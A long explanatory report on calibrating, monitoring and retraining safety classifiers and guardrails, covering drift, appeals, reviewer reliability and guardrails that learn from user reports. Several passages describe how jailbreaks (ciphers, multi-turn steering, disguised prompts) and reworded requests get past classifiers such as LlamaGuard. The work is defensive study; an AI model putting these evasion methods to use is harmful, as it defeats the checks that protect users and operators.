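| 80% | 44% | 94% |

Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a wrong block, so the right threshold is a 20% chance of harm. A curve fitted to the first set of appeals gives an estimated 12% chance of harm in the middle band, so the operator releases the whole band. But 400 of every 1,000 requests released are harmful. Releasing them all avoids 600 wrong blocks, but the 400 misses are as bad as 1,600 wrong blocks.

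If wrongly blocked users were five times as likely to appeal as correctly blocked users at every score, the operator could correct the curve by multiplying the odds of harm by five. But it would need a random audit to learn that ratio, which probably varies with the score. Appeals also provide no labels below the threshold, so they can't help an operator decide whether to lower it.

### Three kinds of drift

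A well-chosen threshold can become wrong without anyone touching it. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, use the standard names for three kinds of drift:

- Covariate shift is a change in what people send, such as new slang or a sudden interest in a new subject.
- Label shift is a change in how common harm is.
- Concept drift is a change in whether the same item counts as harmful.

Concept drift is easy to spot when it comes from a policy change, because the operator wrote the new policy and knows when it took effect. Reviewers then have to relabel old examples before anyone can use them to calibrate or retrain the classifier. Concept drift can also occur while the policy stays the same, because words change meaning. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult.

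### When harm becomes more common

Label shift has an exact correction, provided its assumption holds. Let π be the old share of harmful traffic and π′ the new one. For a calibrated score,

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose harm rises from 0.1% to 0.5% of traffic. The last part of the formula is then about 5.02. A score of 0.20 has odds of 0.25, and multiplying them by 5.02 gives 1.255, so the new probability is 1.255 / 2.255, or about 0.56. A request that was probably fine last month is now more likely than not to be harmful, even though its text and score are the same.

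The operator can move the threshold instead of correcting every score. To keep blocking at a true probability of 0.01, it would have to lower the threshold on the old scores to about 0.002. Ling and Sheng point out that prevalence and the weights given to errors are interchangeable when setting a threshold. A fivefold rise in the prevalence of harm calls for about the same change as weighting a miss five times as heavily.

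The correction is especially important for classifiers calibrated on a balanced test set. Half of Hu's items are harmful. If 0.1% of real traffic is harmful, a calibrated score of 0.85 on such a set corresponds to a probability of about 0.006, which is below the 0.01 threshold.

The operator usually doesn't know the new prevalence either. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, compare two ways to estimate it without new labels. The older method works backwards from the share of traffic that the classifier flags:

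π′ = (share flagged − F) / (R − F),

where R is the recall and F the false positive rate. In the million-request example, the classifier flags 0.29% of traffic. If that rose to 0.65% while R and F stayed the same, harm would have risen to about 0.5%. Their own method corrects every score using a guess at the prevalence, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

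They tested both methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new data, the older method estimated its share at 18.1% on average, and theirs estimated 14.7%. Correcting the scores with their estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% from using the true share. These results are encouraging for moderate shifts, but errors of several percentage points would be far larger than a prevalence of 0.1%.

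The formula assumes that harmful and harmless items each look as they did before, and that only their proportions have changed. That may be reasonable when a news event makes more people post the same kind of abuse, but it fails when people change their wording to get past the classifier.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much disguising prompts can reduce a classifier's recall. LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 unsafe prompts written in plain language, but 50%, 20% and 12% of the same prompts when they were disguised in three different ways. Suppose that harm in the million-request example rose to 0.5% of traffic, but disguises cut recall from 90% to 12%. The classifier would flag 0.26% of traffic, slightly less than before. An operator using the formula above would estimate that harm had fallen by about a third, when it had risen fivefold.

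### How a classifier changes its own data

People who get past a classifier by rewording their requests are reacting to the classifier. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing predicted. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

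The usual response is to retrain on the newest data, deploy the new model, and retrain again on the data that result. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the process settles down if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model. γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly its slope can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

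They also give an example in which retraining never settles. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is below ½, the outcome is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Spammers might behave this way if they flooded a platform when its operator expected little spam and left when it expected a lot. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1, with the maximum error each time. Always predicting ½ would give a quarter of the squared error, but the next retraining would move the prediction to 0.

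A model that has settled is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might perform better because it produces data that are easier to classify. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, the settled model is close to the best one when people react only weakly to the model.

Safety operators can't simply rely on the theorem. It assumes a loss with a single well-defined lowest point, which neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this requirement by making a stronger assumption about how the data change in response to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that retraining isn't guaranteed to settle if any one of the original conditions fails. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But attackers remember what worked last time, so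 an old classifier may face different traffic when an operator redeploys it.

A simpler feedback loop can make a classifier worse even if nobody reacts to it. Suppose the operator in the million-request example retrains only on requests that got through. Harm makes up 0.1% of all traffic but only 0.01% of the new training data, because the 900 harmful requests that the classifier caught are missing. The next version has no recent examples of them and may start letting similar requests through. Those requests then enter the training data, so the version after that may block them again. Stripe's retrained fraud model probably got worse for much the same reason.

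Retraining only on appeals tends to make the next version of the classifier block less, because successful appeals add examples of requests it should have allowed. The earlier example produces 100 labels for permitted requests and 9 for harmful ones. No appeal can show that the classifier now blocks too little.

### How much classifiers have drifted

According to *HALTT* (2026), researchers have repeatedly found that hate-speech classifiers do much worse on text written long before or after their training data. How much of this comes from changing language is less clear.

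Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on 3,000 Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-4o scored best overall, but its F1 on hateful comments fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most of the models declined, and the researchers attribute this to changing language.

However, precision and F1 both depend on prevalence. One small model in the study never labelled anything as hateful, and its scores imply that the hateful share of the sample fell from about 50% to 29%. Combined with GPT-4o's scores, those shares imply that GPT-4o caught roughly 81% of hateful comments in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. By this calculation, the lower share of hateful comments caused about four-fifths of the fall in F1, and worse classification caused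 the rest.

*Hatevolution* avoids this problem in a second experiment, which tested 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair had the same meaning, but one contained a newly coined word or a new sense of an old one. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 9.4%. This is better evidence that new vocabulary alone can change a classifier's verdict.

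Operators can miss drift if they monitor only overall statistics. Xin and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection from news sites, and tested it on comments from 2017. Their measure of overall change in the text was 0.08, far below their alarm threshold of 0.30, and the classifier's average score barely moved. Yet the share of comments that attacked people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points. Toxic comments that the classifier missed had also risen by 1.2 points as a share of all comments, which the researchers could detect only from labels.

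The drift can also come from the classifier's operator. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, varied so much between evaluation periods that the ranking of the models being tested changed. A business that buys such a service may need a new threshold after the operator updates the classifier.

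Classifiers that read an AI model's internal numbers, like the probe at Anthropic, might become unreliable when the model changes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the numbers that a toxicity classifier used as input. Its ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell to chance, but its average confidence only fell from 0.85 to 0.73. They describe the noise as 1% to 2% drift, but that is its size in each of nearly 900 coordinates. Across all of them, the noise that made the classifier fail was more than half the size of the original signal. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on confidence to detect failures, but it provides little evidence about how often real model updates break classifiers.

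### Moving the threshold or retraining

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how the missed items scored. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) found that the harmful items its guard missed tended to have confidently safe scores. To catch them by lowering the threshold, an operator would also have to block many harmless items with similar scores. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error because it can raise the scores of harmful items relative to harmless ones.

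Xin and colleagues retrained their classifier on 800 recent comments, mostly ones it had got wrong or was likely to get wrong. They then tested it on the 2017 comments and repeated the experiment with a classifier trained on one dataset and tested on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. These are the errors as a share of all test comments, calculated from their published accuracy and miss figures:

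| Test data | Misses before | Misses after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 7.7% | 6.1% | 10.8% | 10.6% |
| DynaHate | 15.9% | 8.1% | 28.4% | 31.8% |

On Civil Comments, missed harmful comments and false positives both fell, although false positives fell very little. A threshold change alone could not have reduced both. On DynaHate, the retrained classifier missed half as many harmful comments but wrongly flagged even more harmless ones. Xin and colleagues also used recent data to choose a new threshold for the retrained classifier, while the original classifier kept its old one, so part of the improvement on DynaHate may have come from the new threshold.

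Regular retraining can matter a lot when traffic changes quickly. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, fell in a year from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. A version retrained every quarter on all the data so far was much more stable. Engagement probably changes for different reasons than harm does, so safety classifiers may decline at a different rate.

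Keeping the older data seems sensible for safety classifiers too. In *ParsHate* (2026), a study of Persian hate speech from 2013 to 2022, models trained and tested on a single year did worse overall, probably because one year provided too few examples.

Retraining is also the main way to cover harms the classifier never learned to recognise. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a live guardrail whose updates covered three new categories in this way. If harm suddenly becomes more common, an operator can lower the threshold the same day and then retrain. The retrained classifier will produce different scores, so the operator has to recalibrate it and choose a new threshold.

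## Who appeals, and how reliable the reviewer's verdict is

Choosing a threshold and retraining a classifier both require labels. An appeal produces a useful label only if someone files it and a reviewer then reaches the right verdict for the right reason. The examples so far have mostly assumed that reviewers decide every case correctly.

### Making people work for an appeal

On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community and decide appeals from the people they ban. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that makes banned users do more before a moderator sees their appeal. The experiment ran from April to August 2022 in r/pics, a photo-sharing community with over 29 million members. The system randomly split 880 permanently banned users who appealed into two groups. In the control group, appeals went straight to the moderators as usual. In the treatment group, users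 got an automatic reply with a link to a form. It asked them to name the rule they had broken, explain what had happened, say what they would do differently, and pick which of five sample comments the community should allow. Moderators saw an appeal only after the user finished the form, which took a median of just under five minutes.

| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 438 | 442 |
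| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators therefore read only 30% of the treatment group's appeals and fewer than 10% of its 57 toxic ones, but granted about as many appeals as in the control group. The researchers trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. In the treatment group, users whose predicted chance of success was 10 percentage points higher had about 40% higher odds of finishing the form. This is good evidence that the extra work screens out weak appeals more than strong ones.

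The form also raised the overturn rate from 11% to 32% of the appeals moderators saw, although the bans were no worse. An operator that introduced a similar form could easily mistake this rise for a sign that its classifier was failing.

The experiment can't show whether deserving users gave up. The six fewer successful appeals could easily be due to chance, but so few appeals succeeded that a real loss could also go unnoticed. The 95% confidence interval for the form's effect on the success rate runs from an increase of about 2.5 percentage points to a decrease of about 5.5, which would be half of the control group's rate. Atreja and colleagues describe the 311 people who gave up as insincere or toxic, but the toxicity classifier did not flag the messages of about 259 of them, and the moderators never saw their appeals. The form was only in English, and the researchers collected no demographic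 information. In an earlier pilot, 11 of the 34 people who finished the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, so some of those who gave up may have been confused. Moderators could check whether deserving users gave up by deciding a random sample of the abandoned appeals.

### Who stays silent

TSPA expects most people who appeal to believe sincerely that they did nothing wrong. That belief is probably too common among people whose posts are removed to explain which of them appeal. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed, in which only 18% considered the removal appropriate and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Expecting to be heard also seems to matter, since TSPA reports that longer appeal processes deter people who find it hard to make their case or doubt that anyone will listen.

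Language is another barrier. For *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed users, moderators and others about moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Many users got around moderation by changing letters, using emojis or avoiding certain words. Some Quechua speakers chose Quechua over Spanish because platforms often left it unmoderated. When a wrongly blocked user rewords a post instead of appealing, the operator may mistake the new post for deliberate evasion. The Internet Society's *Content Moderation in the Global South* describes users in North Africa who struggle to report violations, appeal decisions or get help with a hacked account.

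Are (2025), in *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, finds that activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users face barriers when they use automated appeals on Instagram and TikTok. *Who Should Set the Standards?* cites research in which political conservatives, transgender users and African-American users experienced moderation more often than others. If a classifier wrongly blocks members of one group more often and they are less able to appeal, appeals will understate the problem for that group. To correct for this, an operator would need to know what share of each group's wrong blocks lead to an appeal, and none of this research reports that.

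Quint, Theocharis and colleagues point out in *Bystanders and Reporters* that even less is known about the people who send harm reports. Organised groups can supply a large share of these reports. Appeals Centre Europe independently settles disputes between users in the EU and social platforms. In the year covered by its *Transparency Report* (2026), it reviewed just over 2,100 cases in which a platform had left up content that someone considered harmful. Three civil-society organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted about half of these cases. After a single football match in March 2026, another non-profit submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments.

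These reports were often right: the centre sided with the Slovak group, digiQ, in 84% of the cases it reviewed. But the number of reports depends heavily on which groups have the staff to file them, and in which languages. The centre accepts forms in only seven languages, although the disputed content can be in most languages spoken in the EU. If an operator used its harm reports to estimate where hate speech is most common, its estimates would be highest where people are paid to look for it.

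### What appellants want

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several appeal designs in a large online experiment. According to Atreja and colleagues' summary, many participants asked for human review, and those who had room to explain themselves defended their behaviour, added context or questioned the policy. No design made the process seem fairer than the others. However, the cases were hypothetical and every appeal failed, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people feel when an appeal can succeed.

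People who report content want similar things. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), participants most often asked for a timely review and to be told the outcome. Some wanted a human reviewer, and others suggested panels, often of three moderators.

Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, held nine workshops with 33 artists, LGBTQ+ people and people of colour. Participants wanted groups like theirs to have a say in how moderation works, along with better communication and more compassion. The paper illustrates why deciding appeals one at a time may not satisfy them. Facebook's systems for enforcing its "real name" policy repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Brown Eyes and Lone Hill. Many appealed, and Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the systems kept making the same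 mistake until the community went to the press.

### What a reversal means

Treating every successful appeal as a false positive would have mislabelled many of the appeals that r/pics moderators granted. The moderators sometimes discovered that they had missed a joke or some context, but they also lifted bans because a user apologised, understood the rules or had behaved well elsewhere on Reddit. One said that a user's promise to follow the guidelines was enough. In those cases the original ban may have been correct.

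Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, list other reasons why a reversal may not reveal an error. The user may have supplied new evidence, the policy may have changed, the platform may have restored the content as a goodwill gesture, or the appeal reviewer may have been wrong. Let ε be the share of reversals that do not reveal a genuine error. Then

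wrong blocks ≥ (1 − ε) × successful appeals.

If ε is zero, the 100 successful appeals in the earlier example show that at least 100 blocks were wrong. If ε could be as high as 20%, they show only that at least 80 were. This minimum holds no matter who chooses to appeal, so appeals can disprove a claim about accuracy, though they can't confirm one. In the paper's example, a platform aims to get at most 3% of removals wrong but reverses 47,000 of a million. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversed removals were actually correct.

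Appeals Centre Europe's overturn rate depends heavily on whether it includes default decisions. The centre ruled against the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 disputes where it saw the content. In another 7,378, it ruled for the user by default because the platform did not provide the content. Counting those decisions too would raise the overturn rate to 88%, although the centre had not judged whether the platform was right in those cases.

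### How often reviewers disagree

Reviewers can also disagree about the same content. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two reviewers agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), two reviewers checked a computer's topic labels for 200 conversations about legal problems. They agreed 94.9% of the time on whether a label was correct. But they approved 94% of the labels, and two people who approved labels at random at that rate would agree about 89% of the time. That is why kappa was only 0.56.

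The high approval rate might also reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer you have already seen. The paper raises this possibility but doesn't measure it, because no comparison group labelled the conversations from scratch. Appeal reviewers who see the original decision could be anchored by it too. TSPA notes that some platforms make the second review as similar to the first as possible, which keeps decisions consistent but can repeat the mistake that led to the appeal.

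Reviewers agree much more on some tasks than on others. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the paper's authors agreed almost perfectly on whether AI agents had broken written policies. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two people agreed on 27 of 30 agent runs from one benchmark, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52 because violations were rare. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a small study of AI-written content, two reviewers checked 144 outputs and disagreed 120 times about whether an output contained a particular violation.

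Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, compare reviewers with each other and with experts. If reviewers often disagree with each other, the policy is probably unclear or their training hasn't worked. If they agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding, which is harder to notice without expert labels. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when the classifier, appeal reviewers and auditors all misread a policy in the same way, few appeals succeed and the audit looks excellent.

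A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to judge a case. Elswah and colleagues found that moderators often have to review content in dialects other than their own, which leads to many errors. Appeals Centre Europe told Courthouse News that many moderation failures seem to come from limited language expertise and weak review of context. An appeal won't fix these mistakes if the second reviewer lacks the same knowledge.

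### Language models as reviewers

Pinterest has tested language models against expert labels in two policy areas. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each reviewer and a single trained, non-expert person.

| Reviewer | Recall, area A | False positive rate, area A | Recall, area B | False positive rate, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
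| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model verdicts | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Dobi and colleagues conclude that the three models' majority verdict comes close to a single person's. The individual models make different errors, however. A model that misses violations would grant too many appeals, and one that flags permitted content would reject too many. Newer models have since replaced all three and may make different errors. Results also depend on the prompt. In Tian and colleagues' tests on adult content, GPT-5 found 13.5 points more violations than a person with one prompt and 10.3 points fewer with another.

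Two October 2026 papers report worse results on AI agents' behaviour. In *PROBE*, a language model labelled 77% of 207 cases as violations, while people labelled 20%. The model wrongly flagged 121 cases and missed only 4 violations. As an appeal reviewer, it would have upheld almost three-quarters of the wrong blocks. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* used a committee of three much newer models, Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. On the 30-run benchmark described above, the committee found one of the five violations that human reviewers had identified and flagged two runs that those reviewers considered fine. Five violations are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that using several recent models doesn't guarantee good labels, so an operator has to test its model reviewers on its own policies.

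### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

If an operator knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can correct the error share they report. When reviewers check a classifier's blocks, their sensitivity is the share of wrong blocks they recognise as wrong, and their specificity is the share of correct blocks they uphold. Then

true error share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

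Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 judge 12% of blocks to be wrong. The true share is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. Of the roughly 93 wrong blocks in every 1,000, reviewers recognised 75 and missed 19 (figures are rounded). They also judged 45 of the 907 correct blocks to be wrong, for a total of 120.

This method is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it can raise or lower the estimate. Without it, an operator using these reviewers would overestimate the error share when the true share is below 20% and underestimate it when the true share is above 20%. In the million-request example, 69% of blocks were wrong, but the reviewers would judge only about 57% to be wrong.

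The corrected figure is very sensitive to specificity. If specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 12% would imply a true error share of 2.9%. Suppose the operator tests its reviewers on 200 correct blocks and they get 10 wrong. Their specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.98, so the true error share could be from about 4% to 12%. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the audit itself.

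Reviewers' error rates also have to be measured on cases like the ones they are reviewing, because appealed blocks may be harder to judge than average and reviewers may do worse in some languages. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure error rates on a random subset of the sample they use to estimate prevalence. Pinterest normally reports uncorrected figures, but corrects them for labelling errors when the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias could look like a real trend.

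The correction can fix an overall rate but can't identify which labels are wrong. In the example above, 45 of the 120 apparent false positives were correct blocks. If the operator added all 120 to its training data, more than a third would train the classifier to allow something it should block. Such mistakes can also cause wrong updates in a guardrail that adapts to individual reports, even if nobody files false appeals on purpose. The correction also doesn't make the people who appealed representative of everyone the classifier blocked.

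### Getting better labels

An operator can reduce anchoring by having a second reviewer decide the case without seeing the first verdict. Agarwal and colleagues recommend doing this with a sample of successful appeals, using the original evidence and policy, to estimate how many reversals were genuine. Reviewing rejected appeals the same way would reveal wrong blocks that the first appeal reviewer upheld. The queue should also contain other items, because hiding the verdict isn't enough if the reviewer knows that every item is a disputed block.

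TSPA describes a related method, in which the operator mixes cases with known answers into reviewers' normal work. The operator can then estimate the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, which it needs for the correction. The test cases have to look like ordinary ones, which is difficult when reviewers also check a user's history. Old test cases may also not cover the problems reviewers face now.

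Reason codes prevent an operator from treating every reversal as a classifier error. Agarwal and colleagues warn about records with missing reasons, which can mix successful appeals with content that the platform restored in bulk. A simple set of codes might be:

| Reason for the reversal | What to do with the case |
|---|---|
| The classifier was wrong under the original policy and evidence | Count it as a false positive and consider it for training |
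| A human reviewer made the original mistake | Correct the label and improve the reviewer's guidance |
| The policy has changed | Relabel similar old cases under the new policy |
| The user supplied new evidence | Check whether the classifier could have had that information |
| Goodwill, an apology or good behaviour elsewhere | Keep it out of the error count and training data |
| A missed deadline, a bug or a bulk restoration | Fix the process and review the content separately |

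When a policy changes, Tian and colleagues have experts relabel an existing set of test cases and keep both sets of labels. Comparing the two sets shows which verdicts changed because of the new policy, before the operator updates the classifier or retrains its reviewers.

Hard cases may need several reviewers. If three people were each right 90% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right 97% of the time. But reviewers who all misunderstand the policy will agree on the wrong answer. Tian and colleagues found that a majority of three non-experts was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than one. They don't publish the single reviewer's accuracy, so it isn't clear how much shared mistakes reduced the gain.

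Experts can catch such mistakes, but their time is limited. Operators can send them the cases where two blind reviewers disagree, plus a small random sample of cases where they agree. At Pinterest, experts also study widely seen items that the language model labels as violations on several days in a row. They decide whether each item reveals an unclear policy, which is then rewritten; a new threat, which leads to changes in enforcement; or a labelling mistake, which leads to a new test case and a better prompt.

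## Simulations of guardrails that learn from a few reports

Even with reliable verdicts, an operator may have only a few reports about a new kind of mistake, too few for ordinary retraining. Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each report, mostly in simulations where they know the right answer for every request. They call a safety classifier around a language model a guardrail.

### One jailbreak, a thousand variants

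Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with *Rapid Response*. They suggested that AI companies watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block every attack of the same kind, because attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

The experiment used six kinds of jailbreak, such as writing a request in cipher or leading a model towards a forbidden subject over several turns. The researchers gave a language model one successful example of each kind and had it make 1,000 attempts at similar jailbreaks with other harmful goals. They then tried five ways of updating a defence with the results. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, worked best. It cut the success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. When the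 researchers fine-tuned the guardrail on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the generated attempts.

Fine-tuning barely increased refusals of harmless queries, but the test was fairly easy. The harmless queries came from the same public collection as the harmless training examples. Automated filters had removed inappropriate material from that collection, so it probably contained few of the borderline requests that guardrails tend to block wrongly.

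Peng and colleagues also assume that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak soon after the answer goes out, which an operator that relies on harm reports often can't do. They warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer could cause serious harm, since at least one attack has to succeed before the operator can learn from it.

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it believed it could fix jailbreaks rapidly in a similar way, by generating synthetic ones and training a new classifier on them. Other researchers have tried to reduce the human work. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes retraining a detector on its own labels, though such a detector could reinforce its own mistakes if it confidently labels a new attack as harmless. The paper also provides 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 for testing detectors in date order. *GuardrailAgent*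 (2026) describes a system that regularly searches for new research on jailbreaks and adds the attacks it finds to its stored knowledge.

### Turning reports into written rules

Rapid response learns only from attacks that got through. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, use corrections in both directions, so a wrong block can teach the guardrail as well as a miss can. The base guardrail is a small general-purpose language model that answers "allow" or "refuse", and it never changes. The system instead changes a collection of written rules that it can add to the model's prompt:

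1. At the end of each day, a stronger language model reads the reported mistakes and writes up to three broad rules. Each rule recommends allowing or refusing something.
2. The system merges rules with nearly the same meaning and adds up the evidence for them.
3. It searches all the reports so far for groups of similar cases with opposite labels, and writes narrower rules for each side.
4. When a new request arrives, it retrieves up to two broad rules and two narrow ones. If it finds none it can use, the base guardrail decides alone.

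One broad rule in the experiment allowed people in confidential jobs to share general or public information. Two narrow rules covered telling others that a friend had attended a public lecture. This was usually fine if the event was something like an interfaith dialogue, but not if it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs. A single broad rule for both cases would have got one of them wrong.

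### How much evidence a rule needs

A broad rule based on one mistaken report could affect many later decisions, so LiSA waits for more evidence before using it. Simple accuracy would be a poor test, because a rule with one confirming report and no contradictions already scores 100%. LiSA instead starts by treating every possible reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s confirming and c contradicting reports, its estimate follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability. LiSA uses a low point on that curve:

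lower bound = the δ quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c).

If no report contradicts the rule, this simplifies to δ^(1/(s + 1)). With the 10% quantile, one confirming report gives 0.1^(1/2), or about 0.32, and ten give 0.1^(1/11), or about 0.81. If the model's assumptions hold, then after ten confirming reports there is a 90% chance that the rule's reliability is above 0.81.

Kim and colleagues use the stricter 5% quantile and a threshold of 0.55:

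| Confirming reports, with none contradicting | Lower bound, 10% quantile | Lower bound, 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

A rule therefore needs five confirming reports before the guardrail receives it, or seven if one report contradicts it. At these settings, the formal guarantee is only that the rule's expected error rate is at most 50%. A rule with five confirming reports and no contradicting ones should have an expected error rate of about 14%.

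An operator can set separate thresholds for rules that allow, which successful appeals support, and rules that refuse, which confirmed harm reports support. The main experiments used 0.55 for both, which requires five uncontradicted reports. If a miss is much worse than a wrong block, the operator might raise the threshold for allowing to 0.80, so that a rule that allows something would need 13 reports. In the simulations, the surviving rules often gathered so much evidence that changing one threshold revealed little, so Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that separate thresholds control the balance between misses and wrong blocks.

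LiSA's way of counting evidence also makes the test easier to pass than it looks. A new rule starts with one confirmation for every report that day with the same label, whatever its subject. If five users report wrong blocks on five unrelated subjects and nobody reports a miss, every allow rule the system writes that evening starts with five confirmations and passes immediately.

Narrow rules skip the test because they are meant to alert the guardrail that similar cases have received opposite labels. Two such cases are enough to create a rule, so one false report about a case that resembles a genuine one could give the guardrail a bad rule the next day.

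### What LiSA achieved

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two sets of privacy questions and one set of harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents. They simulated five or ten days with 50 or 60 requests a day, and after each day they measured performance on separate requests. They calculated F1 for "allow" and "refuse" separately and took the average. To imitate unreliable users, they also flipped 10% or 20% of the reported labels at random. These are the final scores, averaged over the three sets:

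| Method | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Synapse (retrieves similar past cases) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank (writes broad rules) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

ReasoningBank was the strongest competing method when the labels were correct, but when 20% of them were flipped, it lost more than half of its advantage over a guardrail that never adapted. ReasoningBank can turn a wrong label into a rule that affects many cases, whereas Synapse stores it as a single case, where it does little damage.

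Of LiSA's two additions, the narrow rules helped more when labels were correct. Removing them lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the evidence test lowered it only to 0.959. The evidence test helped much more when 20% of labels were flipped. Removing it then lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854, about the same as ReasoningBank's, and replacing the lower bound with simple accuracy lowered it to 0.883. The evidence test would therefore add little for an operator with very reliable reviewers, but it might help a lot if the operator acts on unchecked user reports.

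The comparison with ReasoningBank is less informative than it looks because Kim and colleagues had to change the system. The original also learns from successes, but their version learns only from reported mistakes, which makes it much like LiSA without its two additions. LiSA also depends heavily on the model that writes its rules. When a weaker model wrote them, LiSA's score with correct labels fell to 0.915, lower than ReasoningBank's.

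### Why real reports would be harder to learn from

In the simulation, LiSA receives a report of every mistake. In the million-request example, only 5% of wrongly blocked users appealed, and people reported only 20 of the 100 misses. Having fewer reports slows learning, but uneven reporting could do more damage. Appeals from some of the people blocked will lower the score of a rule that blocks too much, but a rule that allows too much could keep a high score because few people report the harmful answers.

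The simulated noise also differs from real false reports. LiSA receives only genuine mistakes, and there are only two labels, so flipping the label turns a complaint into a report that the guardrail was right, which nobody files as an appeal. A real false appeal usually comes from someone who was correctly blocked but claims the block was wrong, and the simulation contains no such reports. Its results at 20% noise may therefore be a poor guide to how LiSA would perform when 20% of appeals are unjustified.

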